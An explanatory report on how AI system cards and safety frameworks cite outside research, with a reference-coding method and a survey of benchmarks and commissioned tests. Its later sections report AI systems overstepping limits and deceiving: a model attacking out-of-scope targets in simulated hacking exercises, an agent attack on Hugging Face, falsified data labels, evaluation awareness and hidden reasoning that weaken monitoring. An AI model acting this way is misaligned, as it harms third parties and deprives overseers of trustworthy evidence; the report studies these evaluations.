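# External research in AI developers' system cards and safety frameworks: what the references show about influence

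## What are system cards and safety frameworks, and what counts as outside research in them?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model, reporting how it tested the model and what it found. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Both draw on research by the developer's own staff and on outside research from universities, nonprofits and government institutes. It is hard to see whether the outside research has changed what developers do, and the references in these documents are one of the few places to start looking.

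### Four kinds of document

The oldest of the formats is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone releasing a machine learning model attach a one- to two-page record with nine headings, from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. (They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so later writers often date it to that year.) Above all, they wanted developers to report test results separately for different groups, because an average can hide poor performance for some groups, such as darker-skinned women. Their two sample cards covered a model that detects smiles in photographs and another that detects toxic comments. They intended the cards for a wide range of readers, including software developers, policymakers and people whom a model's errors might harm. Most of these readers would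 use a card to decide whether the model suited their own purpose.

A system card covers more ground and accompanies a different decision, which is whether to release a model and on what terms. The developer's staff write it, and regulators, business customers, journalists and rival laboratories read it. According to *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, Meta introduced public-facing system cards as a prototype in 2022, and an early one covered how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Fakier, in *System Cards Go Hard*, suggests that the first may have come with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in the same year, and dates OpenAI's practice of publishing them to GPT-4 in March 2023. Both are secondary accounts, one of them on a software vendor's blog, so the exact order is uncertain.

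Developers have never settled on one name or layout for these documents. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* covers documents including system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, a "model card" and a separate framework report from Google DeepMind, and a "Safety & Preparedness Report" from Meta. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a public model repository. They counted 947 different section names and found usage information under 97 different labels.

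Developers can also disclose less from one card to the next. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government agency NTIA, gives an example. Meta's card for LLaMA broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a single web-text collection, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. If a card doesn't mention something, that is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen.

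The risk report is newer and broader than the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that a risk report covers all of the company's models at the time of writing, along with its protections, and assesses the overall level of risk. A system card covers one new model and how it changes that assessment. Anthropic's staff write both. The company publishes risk reports regularly but not with every model, and its policy requires a published update when a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. Anthropic uses the assessment in decisions about release and about whether and how to continue training a model.

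In principle, a developer writes a safety framework in advance and then applies it to each model. Frameworks are written for governments and the public as much as for the company's own staff. The standard comparison of them is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR writes there that it introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first company policy followed in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California law now requires large developers to publish one.

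### Inside one card

System cards are now much longer than the two pages the genre started with. The Mythos Preview card, which Anthropic published on 7 April 2026, runs to about 245 pages. It opens with the release decision. Staff carried out a 24-hour review of an early version before letting colleagues use it widely, and opened it for internal use on 24 February. Anthropic later decided against general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access to a small number of partners for defensive security work. According to a footnote, the decision against general release did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's safety framework. Readers therefore can't assume that a framework or test result led to a decision just because the same card discusses them all.

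The next 30 or so pages cover the tests that the framework calls for, on chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Cybersecurity, the subject behind the release decision, takes up only seven pages. The alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developer intends, is by far the longest part, at some 90 pages. Anthropic then devotes nearly 40 pages to the model's possible welfare and ends with general benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), the impressions of its own staff, and an appendix.

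Outside groups appear throughout the card. Anthropic names METR and the research organisation Epoch AI as pre-release testers, along with Andon Labs, which ran a business simulation, and Eleos AI Research, which assessed the model's welfare. It identifies other testers only as "additional external partners", even where it reports their results in some detail. One of these unnamed groups gave the model an unpublished machine learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for the previous model. A day after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected its account of Eleos's findings to match the latest version of Eleos's own report.

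### Why look for influence here?

System cards and their companion reports are among the few public records of what a developer did before a release, since outsiders can't attend internal meetings or read internal documents. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information, which rarely includes precise test conditions and seldom lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. When developers do give outsiders internal access, it is usually under private contracts, and the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

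Several of these authors work at organisations that test models, including METR, and their paper is a case for more auditing, so they have some interest in finding current arrangements inadequate. But the Mythos Preview card supports them on at least one point. Andon Labs tested an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic writes that it regrets being unable to give the testers the final one. The developer that writes a system card knows the facts but also has a stake in how they are presented, so the card is good evidence of what the developer was willing to disclose but weaker evidence of why it acted.

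### Four degrees of distance

"Outside research" here means work by people the developer does not employ, but there are at least four degrees of distance between a piece of research and the company that uses it.

The closest example is what Anthropic calls an automated behavioral audit, which its own staff designed. One AI model acts as an investigator and probes the new model in about 2,300 simulated sessions, and a third model scores the results.

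Joint research has authors from inside and outside the developer, or comes from fellows whom the developer pays or supervises. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), for example, three of the five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research.

A commissioned test is one that an outside body runs with access the developer grants, whether or not the developer pays for it. METR and Epoch AI ran such tests on Mythos Preview before its release.

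Work is fully outside when the developer has neither role. Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges that Zhang and others published in 2024, seems to qualify in Anthropic's case. Anthropic ran 35 of the challenges itself and cited the paper in a footnote.

Distance depends on which developer is using the work, so the same paper can be at two distances at once. The study by Ho and colleagues is joint research when Google DeepMind uses it but outside research when Anthropic does, as it did in the Mythos Preview card. Similarly, Anthropic has released an open version of its audit tool, called Petri, which would be outside research for a rival that used it.

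Fellowships and co-authorship make it harder to separate outside research from in-house work. A developer might fund a young researcher for six months, assign a staff member as supervisor, and let the researcher publish under a university's name. The byline would show the university affiliation but not who chose the question, supplied the model or paid. Counting the paper as outside research would mistake some of the company's own influence for outside influence, while counting it as in-house would overlook the fellow's own ideas. Calling it joint is a fair compromise, but that depends on the authors disclosing the tie, as Ho and colleagues do on their first page. The model card paper is also a mixed case, since eight of its nine authors gave Google addresses and the other gave a University of Toronto address.

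Some work in the Mythos Preview card doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. Anthropic adapted a test environment called LinuxBench, which the nonprofit Redwood Research had built and shared with it privately. Redwood did not run a commissioned test, and the environment was not publicly available. Two long virology tasks came out of work with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, so they count as joint work, though they could be mistaken for outside tests.

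### What a developer can take

Developers can take at least five different things from a piece of research, and they leave different traces.

The loosest form of outside research is a concept. If METR's account of 2023 is right, one example is the idea that a company should write down its danger thresholds in advance. People can pick up a concept in conversation and use it without citing a source. A benchmark is much easier to spot because it has a name and a score. Anthropic reports results on Cybench with a full citation. It also reports results on MASK, which tests whether pressure can make a model state things it believes to be false. The section on MASK has no citation, but a reader can trace the benchmark by its name alone.

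A test result is a finding about one particular model. A developer that uses one learns a fact about its own product, which is quite different from taking an idea. For example, Andon Labs reported that the version of Mythos Preview it tested was substantially more aggressive in business than the two earlier Claude models in the simulation. Anthropic called this a valuable primary source of evidence, since its own testing in such settings was limited.

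Then there are methods, either for training a model or for analysing one. The paper by Ho and colleagues belongs here. Their problem was that benchmarks go stale: a hard one tells you nothing about weak models, which all score zero, and an easy one tells you nothing about strong models, which all score near 100%. Their solution is to put models and benchmarks on one scale, with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

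where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α controls how steeply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the answer between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test, and look for moments when progress sped up. They admit that no single number really captures what a model can do, and chose one for simplicity.

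Anthropic adopted both steps of the procedure. It refitted the scale with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and then compared its own models' recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. A method can be difficult to recognise once a company has adapted it, because the company can borrow the procedure and use hardly any of the original data.

The last item is the policy rule, a sentence in a framework that commits the developer to do something. METR found conditions for halting a deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared. Such shared wording or structure may point to a common source, but companies that read one another's policies would also end up with similar rules.

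### Reference and adoption

This report distinguishes references from adoptions because either can occur without the other. A reference is any visible pointer to a piece of work, such as a footnote, a link, a named benchmark or a named tester. An adoption is a change in what a developer tests, trains, decides or promises that draws on the work.

Take a passage on whether a model might hide information in its written reasoning. Anthropic notes that people sometimes call this "chain-of-thought steganography", and a footnote credits a 2022 essay by Ray. The test itself follows a procedure by Roger from 2025, which is on Anthropic's own alignment research site. On the face of it, Ray's essay supplied a name and the company's earlier work supplied the test. (Ray may of course have put the worry into someone's head at Anthropic. A footnote can't settle that.)

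Outside research can also influence a model without being cited, but this is harder to illustrate because there is no reference to point to. In the card's short section on training data and process, for example, Anthropic writes that the model went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" and names no research. If an outside paper shaped that training, a reader couldn't tell from this passage.

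| | The developer adopted something | The developer adopted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The document contains a reference | The method of Ho and colleagues, which Anthropic credits and now uses to track progress | Ray's essay, apparently cited only for a term |
| The document contains no reference | An outside training method that the developer used but did not mention | Research that the developer never used, or never read |

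A reader can't distinguish the two cells of the bottom row using the document alone, because unmentioned influence and no influence look the same on the page. Separating them takes other evidence, such as publication dates or statements by staff. The top row is easier, but a reference can still look more important than it was. Anthropic still reports Cybench, although Mythos Preview solved every challenge on every attempt and the company no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about leading models. It dropped a set of creative biology questions from SecureBio that it had used before, and said the evaluations it was dropping had played "only a very limited role" in its earlier assessments.

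## How do these documents refer to outside work, and how can the references be counted?

Developers refer to outside work in at least seven ways, only some of which identify the exact work. Anyone counting references has to decide which kinds to include, and that decision can completely change the result.

### Seven forms of reference

The most complete form of reference is a footnote with a full citation. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic cites a paper by Karvonen and others this way, giving the first author's name, the year, the title and a preprint number. Footnotes are fairly rare in the card, at about one every five pages (footnote 22 is on page 113), and some, such as the one on the release decision, aren't citations.

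A bibliography entry has the same details, but in a list at the end of the document. Academic papers nearly always have such a list, but the Mythos Preview card does not.

A bare hyperlink shows readers a few words of ordinary text, and they have to follow it to find out what it refers to. Anthropic uses one to point to its "recent work" on emotion concepts. It also links the words "Serrano et al. 2026" to a preprint, so readers at least see a surname and a year. But many links are unrelated to research. For example, the only other link on the page with the Serrano link leads to a Wikipedia article on a type of random ID number.

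Sometimes a document refers to a benchmark only by name, as with MASK. But someone who searched the card for benchmark names might wrongly record a result for MBPP, a set of programming problems that Anthropic mentions only because it based some tasks in another test on them. Concepts can also appear by name alone, as when Anthropic mentions "emergent misalignment", where training a model on one kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds, without giving a source at that point.

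Developers can also name a tester, which identifies an organisation rather than a publication. This is still useful, because the tester may have published its own account, and readers can compare the two. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, did this for Anthropic's models of November 2026. METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. On the strength of that estimate, thezvi disputed Anthropic's decision that the new model had not reached one of the company's thresholds for autonomy. (METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in capability.)

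The last two forms are thanks and mentions of unnamed partners, which often appear together. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic writes that it gave the model to "various external groups, including government organizations", took their results into account in its overall risk assessment, and is very grateful to them. Readers can't tell whose results these were or what difference they made.

### The newest documents compared

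Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report outside tests, but they differ in where they put the testers' names.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names outside evaluators in its headings. It has separate sections for evaluations by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, and by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Going by the page numbers, these sections fill about three of the 50 or so pages on alignment and "monitorability", which is roughly how easily a monitor can catch a model misbehaving.

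OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) also helps with counting. For biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, OpenAI separates the evaluations it used to assess its capability thresholds from what it calls "additional informational assessments", so readers can see whether a given test was part of the formal assessment.

Google splits its documentation between a model card and a safety report. According to thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model card for that release has 14 pages and the safety report has 217, so counting references in the model card alone would probably miss most of them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has four sections headed "Independent External Safety Testing", each about a page long. One is general, and the others cover weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. Google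 names no testers in these headings but may name them in the text below, so the headings are only a rough guide to its practice.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic names Andon Labs and Eleos AI Research in headings but puts other testers under "Other external testing". The sections on outside tests and assessments together take up about 11 of the card's 245 pages.

Anthropic's practice also varies between documents about the same model. In the executive summary of the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes only that "external testing" produced findings consistent with its own conclusion about the model's AI research abilities. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published the same day, names two of the external evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, but links to their home pages, not to any results. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with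 stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the same two testers along with UK AISI.

References to "testers" also need to be read with care, because Anthropic sometimes uses the word for people who were probably not doing safety research. In the Opus 5.5 announcement, it includes people who tried the model on their own work, one of whom finished a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that "testers" found the new models clearer than earlier ones.

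All three developers use named benchmarks, and sometimes they use the same one for different purposes. Anthropic lists ExploitGym, a set of problems about exploiting software flaws, among the evaluations on which Mythos 5.1 clearly beat Claude Opus 5. OpenAI used difficult ExploitGym problems as the setting for a test of whether Astra would leave a decoy target alone. Google's newer model Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). The article calls this an external evaluation, which could mean that outsiders ran the test or only that they built it.

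### What a citation database would miss

Citation databases may miss references in system cards, because a system card is a file on a company's website, not a journal article, and sometimes has no bibliography. Services such as Scopus and OpenAlex work mainly from the reference lists of scholarly papers, though Google Scholar also includes many reports from ordinary websites. One can easily check a particular case, for instance by looking up the paper by Karvonen and others and seeing whether the Mythos Preview card is on the list of works that cite it.

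Even if a database includes the card, the references often contain too little detail for its software to match. The software could match a full footnote or bibliography entry by title or preprint number. It would probably miss a link behind the words "recent work", because the title isn't in the text, and a surname and year often aren't enough for a reliable match. These databases also aren't designed to treat the name of a benchmark or tester as a citation, and no software can match a partner the developer doesn't name.

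A count from such a database would therefore miss nearly all commissioned tests, even though developers give them whole sections. It would also miss much of the developer's own research if the developer, like Anthropic, tends to link to its own work and save full citations for other people's. So the database could understate the number of outside contributions but overstate their share.

### What published studies have measured

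Researchers who study model documentation have mostly measured things other than its references to outside work. Mamirov and colleagues, for example, checked which categories of information appeared in 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, often superficial, and only about 20% had anything on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

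They also scored 50 models for completeness. Three AI models labelled each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label counted. The whole exercise cost less than $3, which suggests that software could help code references too. Their scoring scheme gives only half a point out of 100 for "paper and relevant links". This item is listed under the model's basic details, so it presumably covers papers about the model itself.

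Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured which evaluation results are public and who reported them. They collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. This study is closer to the subject of this report because it separates developers' reports from other people's. But developers can also take concepts and training methods from outside work, and the database has no way to record those.

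Neither study was designed to count references to outside safety research, so we cannot tell from either one how many pieces of outside work a typical system card refers to, or what share of its methods have an outside source.

### A coding procedure

Someone has to read the cards and code the references by hand to get those figures. Two people following the steps below should reach roughly the same answer.

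1. Fix the documents and the version. Decide whether launch announcements and companion reports count, and note the date of each file, because developers revise them. PauseAI, a campaign group, reports that Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mention of external testing when Google published it on 16 April 2025. Google added a mention of "third party external testers" on 28 April, without saying who they were.

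2. Choose the unit. It can be a mention (each time the developer points to something), a work (each distinct paper, benchmark or report) or a method (each thing the developer did, whether or not there is a reference for it). Counting mentions shows how prominent a work is in the document, and counting works shows how widely the developer's references range. Counting methods is the only option that puts uncited methods in the denominator.

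3. Record the form of the reference. If there are several for the same item, such as a link and a footnote, record them all but count the item once, unless the unit is mentions.

4. Record the distance between the work and the developer. It may be the developer's own work, joint research, a commissioned test or fully outside, and there should also be a code for "unknown". Use the list of authors and their affiliations for this and don't rely on the developer's wording. Reuel and colleagues use a similar field in their data, with the values first-party, third-party and collaborative.

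5. Record the kind of thing taken, which may be a concept, a benchmark, a test result, a method or a policy rule.

6. Record what the sentence does with the work. The developer may follow a procedure, report a score or finding, support a conclusion, borrow a term, mark a difference from its own approach, or just say thank you.

7. Have a second person code a sample, perhaps a fifth of the items, without seeing the first person's answers. Then measure how far they agree, and revise the definitions if agreement is poor.

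The sixth step takes the most judgement, but some cases are easy. Anthropic writes that it internally replicated the evaluation by Serrano and others, which tests whether a model can take an action at a very low rate on request. It added two settings of its own and roughly reproduced the earlier results for Claude Opus 4.5. This clearly belongs under "follows a procedure". Commissioned tests will often belong under "supports a conclusion". *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. This is a real use of outside work, but a test may not have changed anything if it confirmed what the developer already thought.

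In the last step, the simple percentage of agreement can be misleading. If nearly all references are to the developer's own work, two careless coders will agree most of the time by labelling everything that way. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder labels 80% of references as the developer's own and 20% as outside, and they agree on 90% of items. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69, a weaker result than 90% agreement might suggest.

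For comparison, two reviewers working with Reuel and colleagues coded 730 recommendations from 52 papers and reached kappas between 0.865 and 0.895. Coders of system cards will probably agree less, because they need information that isn't in the card to judge distance, and developers often don't explain why they mention outside work.

### Five tools in one card

Section 4.5.1 of the Mythos Preview card is a good test case because it is a short list of methods. Anthropic used them to study what was happening inside the model when it behaved in ways that concerned the company. All of them work with activations, the lists of numbers inside a model that represent what it is processing at a given moment.

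| Tool | What it does | Reference in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Splits activations into separate features | None |
| Activation steering | Adds a vector to activations to change the model's behaviour | None |
| Emotion vectors | Represent emotion concepts, which Anthropic finds by comparing activations on stories about characters with those emotions | Link to Anthropic's "recent work" |
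| Persona vectors | Represent personality traits, which Anthropic finds by comparing activations when models act out different personalities | Link to Anthropic's "prior work" |
| Activation verbalizer | Turns activations into short descriptions in ordinary language | Link to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, and a footnote to Karvonen and others |

Counting each method as one item gives five items, and the kind of thing taken is "method" for all of them. Distance is "unknown" for sparse autoencoders and activation steering because neither has a reference to classify. This doesn't mean that Anthropic invented them. Emotion vectors and persona vectors are provisionally classified as the developer's own work. Only the activation verbalizer has a reference to something that Anthropic doesn't describe as its own, so one of the five methods has an outside reference.

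The count of one outside reference in five depends on how the coder treats joint research. The footnote gives only "Karvonen et al.", so the coder has to look up the other authors. If some of them were Anthropic staff or fellows, the paper is joint research. The count then stays at one in five if joint research counts as outside, but falls to zero if only fully outside work counts. Anthropic calls the persona vectors paper its own, but if that paper also has authors from elsewhere, it is joint too, and counting joint research as outside gives two in five. The safest course is to publish the count under both rules.

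For the approach itself, Anthropic refers to its own card for Claude Opus 4.6. It mentions Karvonen and others to explain that it renamed the tool from "activation oracle" to "activation verbalizer" to distinguish its unsupervised training technique from their supervised one. The sentence uses the paper to show how Anthropic's method differs, so the right code is "marks a difference". This is the only outside reference in the list, and on its own it is weak evidence that Anthropic adopted anything from the paper.

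A second coder might not even agree that there are five tools. Anthropic introduces the list with "These include", so it may be incomplete. The entry on sparse autoencoders also mentions gradient attribution, a way of finding which features matter most to an output. The coder could reasonably count this as a sixth tool with no reference, which would make the share one in six.

The share also depends on the unit counted. Software that extracted the links from this passage would find five, but two of them lead to the same Opus 4.6 card, apparently because the linked words run over a line break. That leaves four distinct works, of which one, or 25%, is the paper by Karvonen and others. Among the three tools that have any reference, the share is one in three. Someone who counted only full citations, as a citation database might, would find a single footnote. If they coded joint research as outside,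 they would conclude that 100% of the research cited in this passage came from outside Anthropic.

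## Which outside tests and benchmarks do developers use to assess their models?

Running an outsider's benchmark already counts as adoption, because the outsider has decided part of what the developer measures. It is much harder to tell whether the results of a benchmark or a commissioned test affected how the developer trained or released the model.

### Benchmarks from outside the company

The table lists five outside benchmarks that Anthropic used in its cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

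| Benchmark | Who built it | What it measures | Where Anthropic lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere | Success at challenges from four hacking competitions | Both cards |
| CyberGym | Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley | Ability to reproduce known flaws in real open-source software | Both cards |
| MASK | The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI | Honesty under pressure | Mythos Preview, with no section in the Opus 4.6 card |
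| LAB-Bench | The nonprofit FutureHouse | Practical skills in biology research, such as reading figures | Both cards |
| Bias Benchmark for Question Answering | Researchers at New York University | Reliance on social stereotypes | Both cards |

Other developers also use some of these tests. xAI reported results on Cybench and MASK in its 2025 card for Grok 4, and OpenAI reported results on the bias benchmark for GPT-5.

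CyberGym is displacing Cybench, another outside hacking benchmark, in Anthropic's system cards. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic listed CyberGym under general capabilities and Cybench with the tests its safety framework called for. Two months later, it reported both in a chapter on cybersecurity but preferred CyberGym, which it considered a better reflection of what the model could do. Each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks gives the model a rough description of a weakness to reproduce. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, so there is still room for higher scores. Anthropic is considering whether to keep reporting competition-style challenges like those in Cybench.

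MASK was less informative because it didn't distinguish Mythos Preview from two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the latter from Anthropic's smallest range. All three had the same high honesty rate, which is reassuring.

Anthropic used LAB-Bench for two different purposes. It lists the part on scientific figures as an ordinary test of how well the model reads images. In the Opus 4.6 card, it also lists LAB-Bench biology questions under its experiments on suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested, a use that FutureHouse probably didn't intend when it built the questions.

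The bias benchmark, from 2021, is the oldest of the five. The model answers questions about people in a short scenario, first without the information needed to answer and then with it. A model shows bias if it picks the stereotyped person when it can't know the answer. Anthropic moved this test and its other tests of everyday conversation to an appendix in the Mythos Preview card because so few people would be using the model.

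Some of the outside benchmarks in the system cards come from rival companies. To test whether Mythos Preview makes up facts, Anthropic used SimpleQA Verified, which Google built from an earlier OpenAI benchmark, and another Google dataset called ECLeKTic. Such benchmarks count as outside research under this report's definition, but their use doesn't show how much influence universities and nonprofits have. A count meant to measure that influence would need to separate rivals' benchmarks from those made by universities and nonprofits.

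### Partial runs and altered questions

Developers often run only part of a benchmark or change it, so two scores with the same name may not be comparable. Anthropic left out five of the 40 Cybench challenges because of "infrastructural constraints". It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each challenge and the other models 30. It also found that it had been marking some correct solutions as wrong, so its scores for older models may not match those it published earlier. For MASK, it used only the public questions.

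Anthropic ran more of the ECLeKTic benchmark for Mythos Preview than it had for Opus 4.6. Google based each ECLeKTic question on a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of 12 languages at the time, then translated the question into the other 11. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 each question only in its original language. For Mythos Preview it added the translations, which makes the test harder because the model has to carry knowledge from one language to another.

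OpenAI also reported part of a suite when it measured how well GPT-6 Astra could control its own written reasoning. The suite, CoT-Control, comes from a 2026 paper that OpenAI cites under the name Yueh-Han, and has over 13,000 tasks built from existing benchmarks. OpenAI reported only the question-answering tasks, on the grounds that the results closely tracked those for the full suite. Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time when the reasoning was of medium length, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (OpenAI wants this number to be low, since a model that controls its reasoning is harder to monitor.)

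Developers sometimes rewrite a benchmark's questions. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench on laboratory protocols, into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give this example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests. They accept that such changes can improve a test, but point out that outsiders can't follow them unless the developer documents them well.

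OpenAI went further with ExploitGym, adding a decoy to some of the hardest problems so that they tested restraint rather than ability. The decoy was a second prize outside the target that the model was supposed to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt on the forbidden prize 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

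OpenAI developed this test after its agents attacked the model repository Hugging Face, an incident in which difficult ExploitGym problems were central. The test's material came from the academic benchmark, but OpenAI seems to have built the test because of the incident.

### Why benchmarks drop out

Developers usually stop using a benchmark because models score near the top, as with Cybench. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic calls the supply of benchmarks for the strongest models a "bottleneck". Most of the benchmarks Anthropic used to calculate an overall capability score were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the score less certain.

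Developers may also drop a test because its answers may already be in the training data. Anthropic listed MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with images, in the Opus 4.6 card but left it out for Mythos Preview after finding many of the images in the training data. Most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, which asks about charts in scientific papers, were also in the training text. Anthropic kept CharXiv because it could check how much this affected scores. It altered 100 items so that the correct answers changed, and Mythos Preview scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. Anthropic couldn't do the same for MMMU-Pro because too few of the questions could be altered without changing their difficulty.

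Near-perfect scores are a particular problem for safety decisions because a benchmark can no longer help rule out dangerous abilities once models do well on it. McCaslin and colleagues explain that a low score on an easy test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a high score is often only a reason to test further. In one of their hypothetical examples, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would rule out expert skill at solving laboratory problems, while a higher score would be minor evidence that the model had that skill.

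This had already happened with Opus 4.6. Anthropic could easily rule out its higher danger level for automated AI research if a model stayed below certain limits on benchmark tasks, many of them Anthropic's own, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those limits. The company relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Anthropic writes that the most significant factor in its assessment of Mythos Preview was its own daily use of the model. So even a company that runs many outside benchmarks may not give them much weight when it decides how dangerous a model is.

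### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

Commissioned tests can stay useful for longer, because the tester can design new tasks for each model. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 is relatively easy to study because METR published its own report. METR assessed whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, survive and spread outside human control, or sabotage an AI company, and concluded that catastrophic risk from these abilities was unlikely. It also estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person two hours and 17 minutes.

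METR could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered METR's questions about how the model had been developed, so METR's conclusion depended partly on information from OpenAI. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Readers should treat the result as less than fully independent, though these terms don't make it wrong. Because the result was favourable, it also doesn't show whether OpenAI would have delayed the release after a worse one.

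### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI names two outside groups in its alignment chapter for Astra, UK AISI and Apollo Research. Both found some misbehaviour and had doubts about what their results meant.

UK AISI built a new test of whether a model would attack targets outside a hacking exercise, in response to real cases in which AI models had attacked open-source software projects. It gave Astra simulated exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so Astra couldn't reach any real systems.

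OpenAI reports that Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When UK AISI ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27%).

The main difficulty is that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence about its real behaviour. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI published the card, so OpenAI released the model without waiting for the results.

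UK AISI also ran an older set of tests in which the model helps with safety research at a simulated AI company. It found no sabotage and very few refusals to help.

UK AISI's supply-chain result showed Astra going out of scope in a way that OpenAI's own tests missed. OpenAI found no attacks on the forbidden prize in its ExploitGym test, and wrote in the card's overview that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. The two findings are compatible, because UK AISI used a different setting and OpenAI was comparing Astra with an older model. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's test might reasonably expect Astra to stay in scope more reliably than it did in UK AISI's. The overview mentions neither UK AISI nor Apollo.

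Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on two of those days. Apollo used six test environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage. In one, the model had to label data for simulated research on AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs.

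Apollo was cautious about this apparently large improvement. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. For comparison on awareness, it had to use the older GPT-5.5 (27.7% at the same high setting) because it didn't have access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

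In its sections on these tests, OpenAI doesn't report changing the model, its training or its release because of either one. In its discussion of monitoring, however, it cites UK AISI's results alongside its own evidence that the model has become harder to monitor. Those results suggested that the tasks Astra could manage without written reasoning may have become about ten times as long.

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added more on the limits of its alignment tests, including a warning that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. OpenAI gave no reason for the addition in the change log, so it is unclear whether outside criticism played a part.

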